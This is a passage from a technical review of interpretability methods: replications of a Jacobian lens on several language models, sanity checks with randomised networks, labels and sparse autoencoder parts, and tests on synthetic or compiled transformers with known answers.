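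Nanda raises the subtler possibility that the model does no two-step reasoning at all. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might combine a general "Frenchness" with a general "capital city" in a single step to get Paris. Swapping France would then work because it changes the Frenchness, but swapping Paris should work about equally well, since both words share it. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate was significantly more effective than swapping the answer, and he considers this good evidence against the idea.

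A direction for the concept found without the lens might also work just as well. To check, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over other prompts that implied the same hidden concept and split the resulting direction into a part made of at most 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance. Swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the relevant J-lens directions at their original values. So the small J-lens part accounts for most of the effect, at least on prompts like these.

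Patching provides a similar cross-check on the arithmetic results. On $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers of Claude Opus 4.5, and patching identified the same layers. Nanda gives this particular weight because the patching directions came from simple differences between average activations, so the lens cannot have produced the pattern.

### Four claims in one paper

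Anthropic invited comments on the work before publication and released them as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Nanda's review is among them. He is an outsider, but he had an advance draft, and the lens's authors thank him for feedback.

His review is most useful for separating the paper into four claims and judging each one. The scientific claim is that models have a shared working memory that holds some intermediate values during a single pass through the layers. He is persuaded, mainly by the swaps of steps that appear in neither the input nor the output, though he says he already expected something similar. The methodological claim is that both the logit lens and the J-lens give access to this memory and that the J-lens does it better. He accepts this too but finds it much less interesting.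 The memory could exist even if the J-lens were hardly an improvement over the logit lens.

He is only somewhat persuaded of the practical claim, that the lens is useful for work such as auditing a model for harmful tendencies. He expects it to suggest hypotheses that an investigator might not have thought of, but also to produce many false alarms and omissions, and he would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation. He offers no strong opinion on the philosophical claim, that the memory resembles the "global workspace" in a well-known theory of consciousness. That workspace is a limited store that many separate processes in the brain can read. He says the theory did yield useful predictions, but that it is easy to read too much into an analysis made after the results are in.

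### What the replications can show

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia rebuilt the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from a different developer. They used 25 passages instead of 1,000 and skipped the first four tokens of each, where activations are unusually large. They had to write new prompts for the six tests, because a two-step question is useful only if the model can answer it without writing out its reasoning.

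| Test | J-lens's lead over the logit lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Outcome on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step facts | Modest | Weak effect; swapping the answer worked better |
| Associations | Modest | Poor scores, which Nanda still counts as a success |
| Other languages | Substantial | Replicated, for readouts and for interventions |
| Misspelled words | Substantial | Replicated |
| Poetry | Substantial | Failed |
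| Arithmetic | Substantial | Failed |

They also found weak to moderate effects when they swapped an item the model was about to name, and when they told it to keep a concept in mind during another task. Nanda concludes that the core claims replicate. That seems right for the broad claim that the lens picks up something real in a second family of models, with a fortieth of the data. But only two of the four tests with a substantial lead on Claude held up. He suggests that mistakes or a weaker model may explain the failures, which is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm either explanation. He also has a reason for his verdict on associations, since his prompts allowed only one correct word and related words ranked high, but he reached that verdict after seeing the scores.

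The two-step facts matter most, because they supplied much of the causal evidence on Claude. On Qwen, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate, which is closer to what the "Frenchness" explanation predicts. Nanda thinks the facts Qwen could manage were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that may be related by a simple shift. If so, the prompts didn't test the claim. Either way, the evidence that the intermediate is separate from the answer comes only from Claude.

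*JLence* gives more detail, on four smaller models, though it is the work of one person following a blog post's description. The repository lists five of six main findings as reproduced. A single swap of France for China changed the answers about capital, language, continent and currency in models from both families. A control tested whether the same swap would leave answers about Germany unchanged. It did on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but it disrupted them on the 1.5-billion version, and on Gemma-2-9b it raised the probability of "Beijing" as Germany's capital to 0.72. There the swap acted on something more like "European country" than on France.

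Selectivity was the finding that did not reproduce on the small models. On Claude, exchanging Spanish for French changed the answer to "which language is this?", but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Ablating the most active lens directions also damaged multi-step reasoning far more than ordinary prediction. On the small models, the exchange changed the continuation to French too. On Gemma-2-9b, removing 40 lens-derived directions cut multi-step performance by 35.6%, and removing random directions cut it by 31.8%. The ablation method differed from the original, so this is weak evidence against the result on Claude, but it is a good reason not to assume the result holds for small models.

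The J-lens did worst in a test on GPT-2, a model from 2019, in versions with 124 million and 355 million parameters. A self-described beginner measured how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction on 60 held-out prompts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 layers of the larger one. Fitting the J-lens on five times as much text made no real difference. Skipping more of the opening tokens improved its early-layer ranks about twentyfold, but it was still far behind the logit lens.

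The GPT-2 result contradicts the original work less than it seems to. Gurnee and colleagues also report that the J-lens comes last on next-token agreement, and the GPT-2 test had no prompts with a known hidden step. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The J-lens did worse at picking out tokens one to five places further ahead too, which is harder to dismiss because it is supposed to add information about later positions. Even so, model size may explain much of this. In *JLence*, the logit lens did about as well as the J-lens on next-token agreement in the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but did worse on the 7-billion version.

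The GPT-2 test is more valuable for the flaw it exposed in the scoring. Both lenses end with a step that adds a fixed amount to each token's score. The amount differs by token and correlates at 0.66 with the logarithm of how common the token is. Removing this step made the ranks of both lenses far worse, and the J-lens still lost. When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in the J-lens's matrix, the J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever came top, all of them generic filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the correct next token, so a readout that ignores its input can still score well.

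The tuned lens has a similar problem on Claude. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the early layers, its advantage in predicting the next token comes entirely from the vector $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. Researchers could detect this by counting how many different tokens ever reach the top of the list, but not from an average rank.

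## Testing the method where there should be nothing to find

Null controls routinely compare a real case with an empty one. This comparison easily catches a lens that outputs the same nine filler tokens for every prompt, because the lens outputs them even when the prompt contains nothing to find.

The comparison tests different things depending on what the researcher scrambles to create the empty case. If a researcher testing the Jacobian lens randomizes the model's weights, any hidden step that still appears in the lens's output cannot come from training. If the researcher keeps the weights but swaps the expected words between prompts, the comparison shows how often a word expected for one prompt ranks near the top on another, such as "spider" on a question about champagne. If only the fitted matrix $J_\ell$ is random, the comparison shows how much the fitting contributes. Researchers have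 run all these kinds of controls on saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the results were harder to interpret than they first seemed.

### Random weights and saliency maps

A saliency map is an attribution shown as an image, with one score for each pixel of the input. People long judged these maps by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed the danger by comparing the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without a neural network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted may conclude that the network relied on the bird, even though an edge detector would highlight a similar outline.

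Their main test starts with a trained image classifier, such as Inception v3, and a saliency map for one image. They replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers, then randomise the next layer down as well, and continue through 17 blocks until no learned weights remain. At each stage they recompute the map and measure how similar it is to the original. In another version they randomise one layer at a time and leave the rest intact, to see which layers the map depends on.

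The plain gradient and GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using the last convolutional layer, both changed when parts of the network were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, did not change however much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by GradCAM, did not change either. A map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one doesn't help find what is wrong with the trained one.

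A companion test randomises the labels on which the network trains. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of a set of images and trained a network until it matched more than 95% of them. Such a network has memorised its examples and can only guess on new images. They compare the test to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. An explanation that stays the same when the labels are shuffled can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses. The guided backpropagation maps did change in this test, but they still gave positive scores to most of the handwritten digit in the picture, and an observer could easily have accepted them.

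Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input seem not to depend on the network if one plots the absolute values of the scores, but seem to depend on it entirely if one keeps the signs. The bird stayed recognisable after several blocks were randomised, and the rank correlation between the absolute values stayed high. But the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. This happens because the methods multiply by the input. Suppose a picture has four pixels with brightness $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, and the trained model is linear with weights $(3, -2, 2, -1)$. Gradient times input gives $(0, 0, 2, -1)$. With random weights $(-1, 2, -1, 1.5)$ it gives $(0, 0, -1, 1.5)$. Both maps are blank on the dark pixels and strong on the bright ones, whatever the weights. The rank correlation is 0.78 for the absolute values and $-1$ for the signed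 ones, and over many random draws the averages are 0.89 and 0.

The test is still in use, and its results are still ambiguous because they depend on how similarity is measured. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran it on a new image classifier and found greater similarity with Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, than with rank correlation, which compares only their order.

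### When the random network gives the right map

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result also depends on the task. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each picture contains only a digit, so a correct map highlights the digit. A random network that responds to ink at all will also produce a map that highlights the digit. The two maps then agree through no fault of the method. Photographs in standard collections have a milder version of this problem because they tend to show one object in the centre.

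In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses for the comparison. Yona and Greenfeld's remedy is to average over all the tasks $t$ that an image could belong to:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(A(x; M_t) - A(x; M')\big)\,P(t \mid x),$$

where $A(x; M)$ is the map for image $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random one.

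They then built tasks in which the correct map differs from what a random network would highlight. In the simplest, they took half the digits, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained the network to identify which digits were incomplete. In another, they put a rectangle or a circle beside some of the digits and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, both to 99% accuracy. They also joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the photograph that belonged to a fixed group of five classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs on a random network but only the espresso on the trained one, so it passed the revised test, as the plain gradient did.

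The evidence consists of example maps rather than similarity scores, so it shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the network but not how strongly. That is enough to refute the general verdict against the method, but it does not justify using the method on the original images. If a photograph of a lone bird gives the same map with trained and random weights, that map contains no evidence about what training did, even if it highlights the right thing. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle that an explanation should depend on the model. They worry that both methods satisfy it once the task is fair, so the test gives no reason to prefer either.

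### Random labels for a probe

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) keep the network unchanged and randomise what a probe has to predict, to test whether the probe has merely memorised its labels.

Suppose the real task is to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, the researcher draws one label at random for each word in the vocabulary and gives it to every occurrence of that word, whatever its role in the sentence. "River" might become an adverb everywhere. The labels now have no linguistic meaning, and a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its label. Because words recur, a probe that memorises can also do well on new sentences. Its ceiling is the share of test words that also appeared in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. The gap between the two tasks is the probe's selectivity:

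$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang tried this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The multilayer probes below have one hidden layer.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
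| Multilayer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

These probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large multilayer probe learns arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it made no real difference. Using a far smaller hidden layer did help. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large multilayer probe scored slightly higher on random labels than on real ones (93.0% against 92.3%).

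The two probes also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the multilayer probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural name, while the linear probe did so much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the multilayer probe picked up separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name, then combined them itself. If so, the probe's labels may reflect a distinction that the network doesn't make.

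Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) built one by giving each word in its data a random part of speech, and Barez and colleagues include selectivity in their 2026 survey. They treat low selectivity as a reason for doubt, which seems right, because the probe could have reached its score by memorising but didn't necessarily do so.

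The main objection is to the claim that only the probe can learn the control task. To remember that "river" is labelled an adverb, the probe must first recognise "river", and the network's activations affect how easy that is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that control tasks are unlike language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but it has a single label in a control task, so the ideal way to solve the task is pure memorisation.

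*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The total includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so anything the probe memorises adds to it. Across ten probe settings this total stayed stable while accuracy did not, so the probe did not need to be tuned for selectivity.

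Many current probes predict a property of a whole prompt, such as whether a statement is true. A control task for these probes has to assign random labels to something that recurs in both training and test data, such as the statement's topic or template. If every prompt gets its own random label, the probe learns nothing that carries over to new prompts, and its control accuracy will be near 50% however flexible it is.

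### A tie with a random network

Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained recurrent network, which had random weights and took ELMo's basic word vectors as input. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3% on it, against 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. ELMo's training seems to have added almost nothing if we look only at accuracy, but selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo. Word identity is easier to read from the untrained network, and since most words nearly always have the same part of speech, a probe can do well by memorising words. This is harder with ELMo's second layer, so the same accuracy has to come from something else. Hewitt and Liang cite an earlier experiment by Zhang and Bowman, in which training the probes on less data gave them less chance to memorise and opened a clear gap between trained and untrained networks.

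When a trained network and a random one get the same score, the score may be too easy to reach, and training may still have achieved something. Random networks scramble their input without erasing it, so different words still get different vectors, and a probe can often use those differences.

The same point helps to explain a result in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. In the equivalent experiment for language models, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues gave BERT, a language model from 2018, entirely random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through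 it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on held-out sentences.

These findings probably have different causes. Anyone who tests 100 directions at the 5% level should expect about five hits by luck, which would explain the salmon result. The probe's success is less likely to be luck. The random BERT gives "awful" and "wonderful" different vectors, the average over a sentence keeps a trace of each, and the probe can learn which traces go with bad reviews. In that case sentiment can be decoded from the activations, but it would be wrong to conclude that BERT had learned to represent it.

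### The random-network test

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a hypothesis test, which works for any technique that yields a number:

1. Choose a statistic $T$ that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe, and compute it on the trained network to get $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Make $B$ copies of the same architecture with random weights.
3. Run the whole technique on each copy, including any training of probes, to get $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
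4. Count how many random copies did at least as well as the trained network, and compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

Adding one to the numerator and denominator of the p-value keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen level. With 20 random networks, the number in their experiments, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21$, or 0.048. A layer is therefore significant at the 5% level only if it beats all 20. A researcher who tests 12 layers and applies the simplest correction for multiple tests would need at least 239 random networks before any layer could pass.

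They tried the test on three probing tasks. For sentiment, they fitted a probe to each layer of the trained BERT using 1,000 sentences. Every layer beat random guessing with a large effect size, but none differed significantly from the random networks. For parts of speech, with 500 sentences, only the middle layers stayed significant in this comparison, and the effects shrank substantially. The sentiment result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a layer loses significance if even one of the 20 random networks does well by chance. The effect sizes also rose towards the later layers, so a larger experiment might well find a difference there.

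The last task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small open model. This time Méloux and colleagues kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone beat random guessing by an effect size of about $Z = 100$, where $Z$ conventionally counts standard deviations. By the final layers, the trained model beat the versions with random layers by about $Z = 25$. However, the researchers write that random layers make location harder to read, while their figures for explained variance rise from 0.12 for the word vectors to 0.38 after the random layers, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

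A fully random network tests whether training matters at all, while one that keeps the trained word vectors tests whether the layers add anything to the information already in those vectors. The second test is close to Garg's question about how much of a map of the world one could read from place names alone. Méloux and colleagues suggest randomly rotating the activations as another control, but this is useless for a linear probe, which works just as well on rotated activations because its weights can rotate with them. Rotation makes sense only for techniques that attach meaning to individual coordinates, such as labels for single neurons.

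Even with full randomisation, a test at the 5% level still produces a false finding in up to one in twenty cases where there is nothing to find, so Méloux and colleagues overstate the case when they write that no such artefacts can remain. They also call correcting these artefacts "a very low bar", because they think the deeper problem is that rival explanations fit the same data equally well.

### SAEs on random transformers

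Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of comparison for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on activations from Pythia models of many sizes and from the same architectures with weights randomised in several ways. They then compared how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations and how well automatically written labels predicted when the latents would be active. In many settings, the SAEs for random transformers scored about as well as those for trained ones.

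A likely reason is that a random transformer still passes on which token it has just read. A latent that is active only on the word "river" is easy to label, and the label will predict its activity almost perfectly. The label is correct, but it describes a pattern in the text that exists without any training. If this is the explanation, SAEs on trained models may contain much more than word detectors and still get the same average score, because the score counts a latent for "river" as much as a latent for irony. Heap and colleagues call the usual scores useful but insufficient, so they recommend also measuring how abstract a latent is and routinely running random controls.

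### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the trained network and randomise parts of the SAE. The encoder is the part that sets the latents' strengths, and the decoder is the dictionary of directions. The controls use the same data and training settings as an ordinary SAE:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions keep their random starting values, and the encoder learns to use them.
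- With a frozen encoder, random numbers fix what each latent responds to. Only the threshold for responding and the decoder learn.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, everything learns, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from watching an ordinary SAE train. After 5% of its training, the SAE explained 0.80 of the variance even though most of its directions had barely turned. By the end, it explained 0.86.

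Korznikov and colleagues compare the SAEs on four scores that researchers commonly use as evidence of meaningful latents.

Explained variance measures how well the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ matches the activation $h$:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \mathbb{E}[h] \rVert^2}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always giving the average activation.

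Automated interpretation tests how well a short description of a latent predicts which passages activate it. For each of 200 random latents, the language model GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 passages that activate the latent most strongly and writes a description. A separate instance of GPT-4o-mini gets the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

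Sparse probing tests whether a single latent tracks a known concept, such as a profession, the sentiment of a review or a programming language. The researcher picks the latent whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, and trains a linear probe on that latent alone. A probe that guesses at random would score 0.5.

RAVEL is a benchmark for editing facts inside a model. To change the country of Paris to Japan, the researcher encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copies selected latents from Tokyo to Paris, and decodes the result back into the model. After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country of Paris but still outputs French as its language. The score averages the rate at which intended changes happen and the rate at which other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing therefore scores about 0.5, because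 it leaves the other facts unchanged but makes none of the intended changes.

The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. The dictionary has 73,728 latents, of which about 160 are active at a time. Each value is an average over three training runs.

| Score | No information | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
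| Explained variance | 0 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| RAVEL editing | about 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In a single run, the trained SAE scored 0.90 on automated interpretation and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Some latents in the controls still had reasonable descriptions, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

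### Whether the controls match trained SAEs

The abstract overstates the controls' performance when it says they match trained SAEs on interpretation, probing and editing. Its probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and its editing figure from the soft-frozen one, and neither control matches trained SAEs on both. The paper's appendix compares trained SAEs with controls 30 times, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Each SAE and control was run only three times, so the other comparisons could easily have missed real differences.

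The gaps also look different once we subtract the score a useless SAE would get. On probing, the frozen decoder achieves 87% of the trained SAE's lead over guessing, so the control does cast doubt on that score. On editing, it achieves only a quarter of the trained SAE's lead. Korznikov and colleagues report editing scores of 0.57–0.62 for frozen decoders at other settings and call them surprisingly good, but these are not far above the score for doing nothing.

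On the other two layers, the editing test reveals little about any SAE, because editing hardly works even with the trained ones. The trained SAEs scored 0.51 on layer 19 of Gemma and 0.53 on Llama, and the controls scored 0.48–0.52. One of the Llama controls failed to train, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.5 on probing, yet it got 0.485 on editing. Before drawing conclusions from a tie between a control and a trained SAE, a researcher needs evidence that the score can go up when the technique succeeds.

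The soft-frozen decoder raises a different problem, because it is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with cosine similarity 0.8 to its random start $d_0$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $d_0$, and training is free to choose it. Gemma's activations have 2,304 coordinates, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can reach about 0.6 with a real feature, some thirty times as much. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than 1 in $10^{315}$. This rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature, but not one that points substantially towards it. Meanwhile the encoder can learn whatever it likes.

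A follow-up by Korznikov and colleagues suggests that this learning matters for editing. They raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, which cut the freely chosen part from 0.6 to 0.44 and 0.31. The editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.71 and 0.68, but it was 0.56 when the same kind of random directions could not move at all. So small adjustments are enough to keep most of the ability to edit, which is lost if the directions are fixed. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how stable the scores are as the limit tightens. But the drop when the directions are fixed is at least as informative, and because of it we can't conclude from the soft-frozen tie that random directions are good enough.

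Probing scores don't follow this pattern. Fully frozen random directions scored 0.67, slightly better than soft-frozen ones at any limit. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of latents some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The SAE also reads activations from a trained network, so even random directions pick up some of what the network represents. In the main comparison, the frozen decoder's directions were drawn from a random distribution with the same covariance as real activations. They explained 0.57 of the variance, compared with 0.43 for directions drawn without that information.

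Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not a judgment of SAEs, and the evidence supports that narrower claim. They also report that most types of SAE recovered few of the true features in synthetic data. They recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE train all three controls alongside it, use several random seeds, and look at the gap between the SAE and the controls on each score separately. Training one SAE of this size took about 12 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, so the controls are practical to train.

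### What each result licenses

| What the researcher randomises | If the output changes or the score drops | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| All the network's weights | The output depends on what the network learned | For these inputs and this measure, the output is no evidence of what the network learned |
| The layers, but not the word vectors | The trained layers add something to the vocabulary | The word vectors may account for the whole result |
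| The labels a probe has to predict | Memorising can't easily explain the probe's accuracy | The accuracy may come from the probe, and the network may or may not represent the property |
| The SAE's encoder or decoder | Training that part improved the score | The score can't show that the part learned anything, though it may have |

When a control does as well as the real case, changing the test can help locate the fault. Guided backpropagation no longer seemed unaffected by the network after Yona and Greenfeld changed the task. When Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity as well as accuracy, ELMo did better than an untrained network. If the control still does as well on tasks where the two cases should differ, and with scores known to respond to success, the technique itself is more likely to be at fault.

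It is easier to read too much into a pass than into a failure. For example, a saliency method could use the network's weights to seed a random-number generator and overlay the output on the image. Randomising any layer would change the picture completely, so the method would pass Adebayo and colleagues' test even though every pixel was meaningless.

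## Testing the method where the answer is known

A saliency method that only overlays random noise would fail at once on a network whose workings were already known. Researchers usually have to build such test cases. The most artificial use invented activations with no network at all. Others use transformers compiled from a written program or trained to follow a given algorithm. The least artificial use ordinary language models on tasks where the researcher knows which quantities the answer depends on. As the cases become more natural, researchers can be less certain that the supposed answer is right.

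### Activations built from a chosen dictionary

Before freezing parts of SAEs on real models, Korznikov and colleagues tested ordinary SAEs on invented activations. They chose 3,200 random directions $f_i$ of length 1 in a space of only 100 dimensions, and built each activation as

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if direction $i$ is active and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is a random positive strength, usually near 1. SAEs assume that real activations look like this, so the test favours them. Earlier synthetic studies typically had about twice as many directions as dimensions. Here the ratio is 32, the same as in the team's SAEs for Gemma and Llama.

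In one setting, every direction is active with probability 0.00625. In the other, the probabilities range from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, because real features also vary greatly in how common they are. Both settings average 20 active directions at a time. Korznikov and colleagues gave four SAE designs the correct number of latents and the correct number to activate. TopK keeps the 20 strongest latents for each activation. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so a single activation can use more or fewer than 20. JumpReLU learns thresholds, and Matryoshka arranges its dictionary in a hierarchy.

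The score for each true direction is its cosine similarity with the closest direction $d_j$ in the SAE's dictionary:

$$\mathrm{Recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{f_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert f_i \rVert\,\lVert d_j \rVert}.$$

A perfect match gives a similarity of 1, but even a useless dictionary scores above 0, because the closest of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions will have a similarity of about 0.35 by chance. The threshold for counting a match therefore needs to be much higher than 0.35.

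With equal probabilities, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a similarity above 0.8.

A dictionary can explain two-thirds of the variance even if its directions are wrong. Suppose it holds 3,200 random directions unrelated to the true ones. The best of them for a given activation has a cosine similarity of about 0.35, so it accounts for $0.35^2$, or 12%, of the activation's squared length. The best direction for the remainder then accounts for roughly 12% of what is left. If 20 steps all went equally well, only $0.88^{20}$, or 8%, would remain. Later steps would do somewhat worse, and an SAE has to choose its latents all at once, but it could still easily reach 0.67.

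Korznikov and colleagues call this the simplest setting, but it isn't obviously easy. Even an SAE that already had the true directions could not easily identify the active ones. If it measured each direction's strength by projecting the activation onto it, overlap with the other active directions would add noise of about 0.45 to a true strength near 1, and dozens of inactive directions would look as strong as an active one. TopK found the directions anyway, so the data alone don't explain why the other designs failed. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit leaves less room for alternative dictionaries.

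With unequal probabilities, all four designs explained 0.71 of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the others recovered 7–9%, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. Training rewards recovering frequent directions, since the most frequent 8% account for about 55% of all activity in these data and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. If TopK's recovery followed frequency closely, the directions it missed account for little more than 1% of activity, but they could include the rare and dangerous behaviours a researcher is looking for.

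TopK also came first on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. But on Gemma, TopK SAEs with frozen random parts were competitive with fully trained ones, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's lead is an artefact of the simplified data. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they made the Gemma comparison with the same scores they had found insufficient to show that an SAE has learned real features. TopK might recover more of Gemma's features without those scores reflecting it.

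*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a latent can closely match a feature's direction and still stay inactive when the feature is present. The paper's test gives a toy model one feature at a time, sets the matching latent to zero, and compares the drop in that feature's output with the change in all the other features' outputs. The paper also warns about matching by absolute value, which treats a direction and its opposite as equally good, even though steering along the opposite direction would push the wrong way.

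### Transformers compiled from a program

Synthetic activations can test a dictionary, but they contain no computation for a method to explain. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a working transformer. One such program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". In the compiled model, an MLP marks every "x" and an attention head averages the marks. Because this mechanism is known, a method that attributes the output to some other component is clearly wrong.

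Compiled models are less realistic than trained ones. *Tracr* acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes a more immediate problem. Most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, and no two features share a direction, so a method could do well just by looking for whatever isn't zero. That strategy would be useless on a trained network.

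### Models trained to follow a given circuit

Gupta and colleagues therefore train transformers to follow known circuits. A circuit is the set of components and connections in a network that performs a task. They start from an existing procedure that pairs each variable in an algorithm with a component of the transformer. During training, the procedure replaces a component's value with the one it takes on a second input, makes the same change to the paired variable, and penalises any difference between the transformer's output and the algorithm's.

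This procedure never patches components outside the circuit, so they can still affect the output. Suppose the algorithm is $3x + 2$ and the transformer has three nodes. The circuit's only node computes $3x + 2$. The two spare nodes each compute $x$, and the model adds the first spare node's value to the output and subtracts the second's. These values cancel, so the output is always correct, and patching the circuit's node always has the correct effect. But at $x = 1$, patching only the first spare node with its value for $x = 5$ changes the output from 5 to 9.

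The stricter version of Gupta and colleagues adds a penalty for each component $V$ outside the circuit:

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{IntInv}$ is the output of model $M$ on input $b$ when $V$ takes its value from input $s$, and $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$. The penalty is small only if patching the spare components does not change the answer.

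InterpBench contains 86 such models. In the 16 main ones, patching components outside the circuit had little effect, and in the example Gupta and colleagues show, the weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained transformer. However, when they set components to zero instead of patching them, some components outside the circuit did affect the output. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

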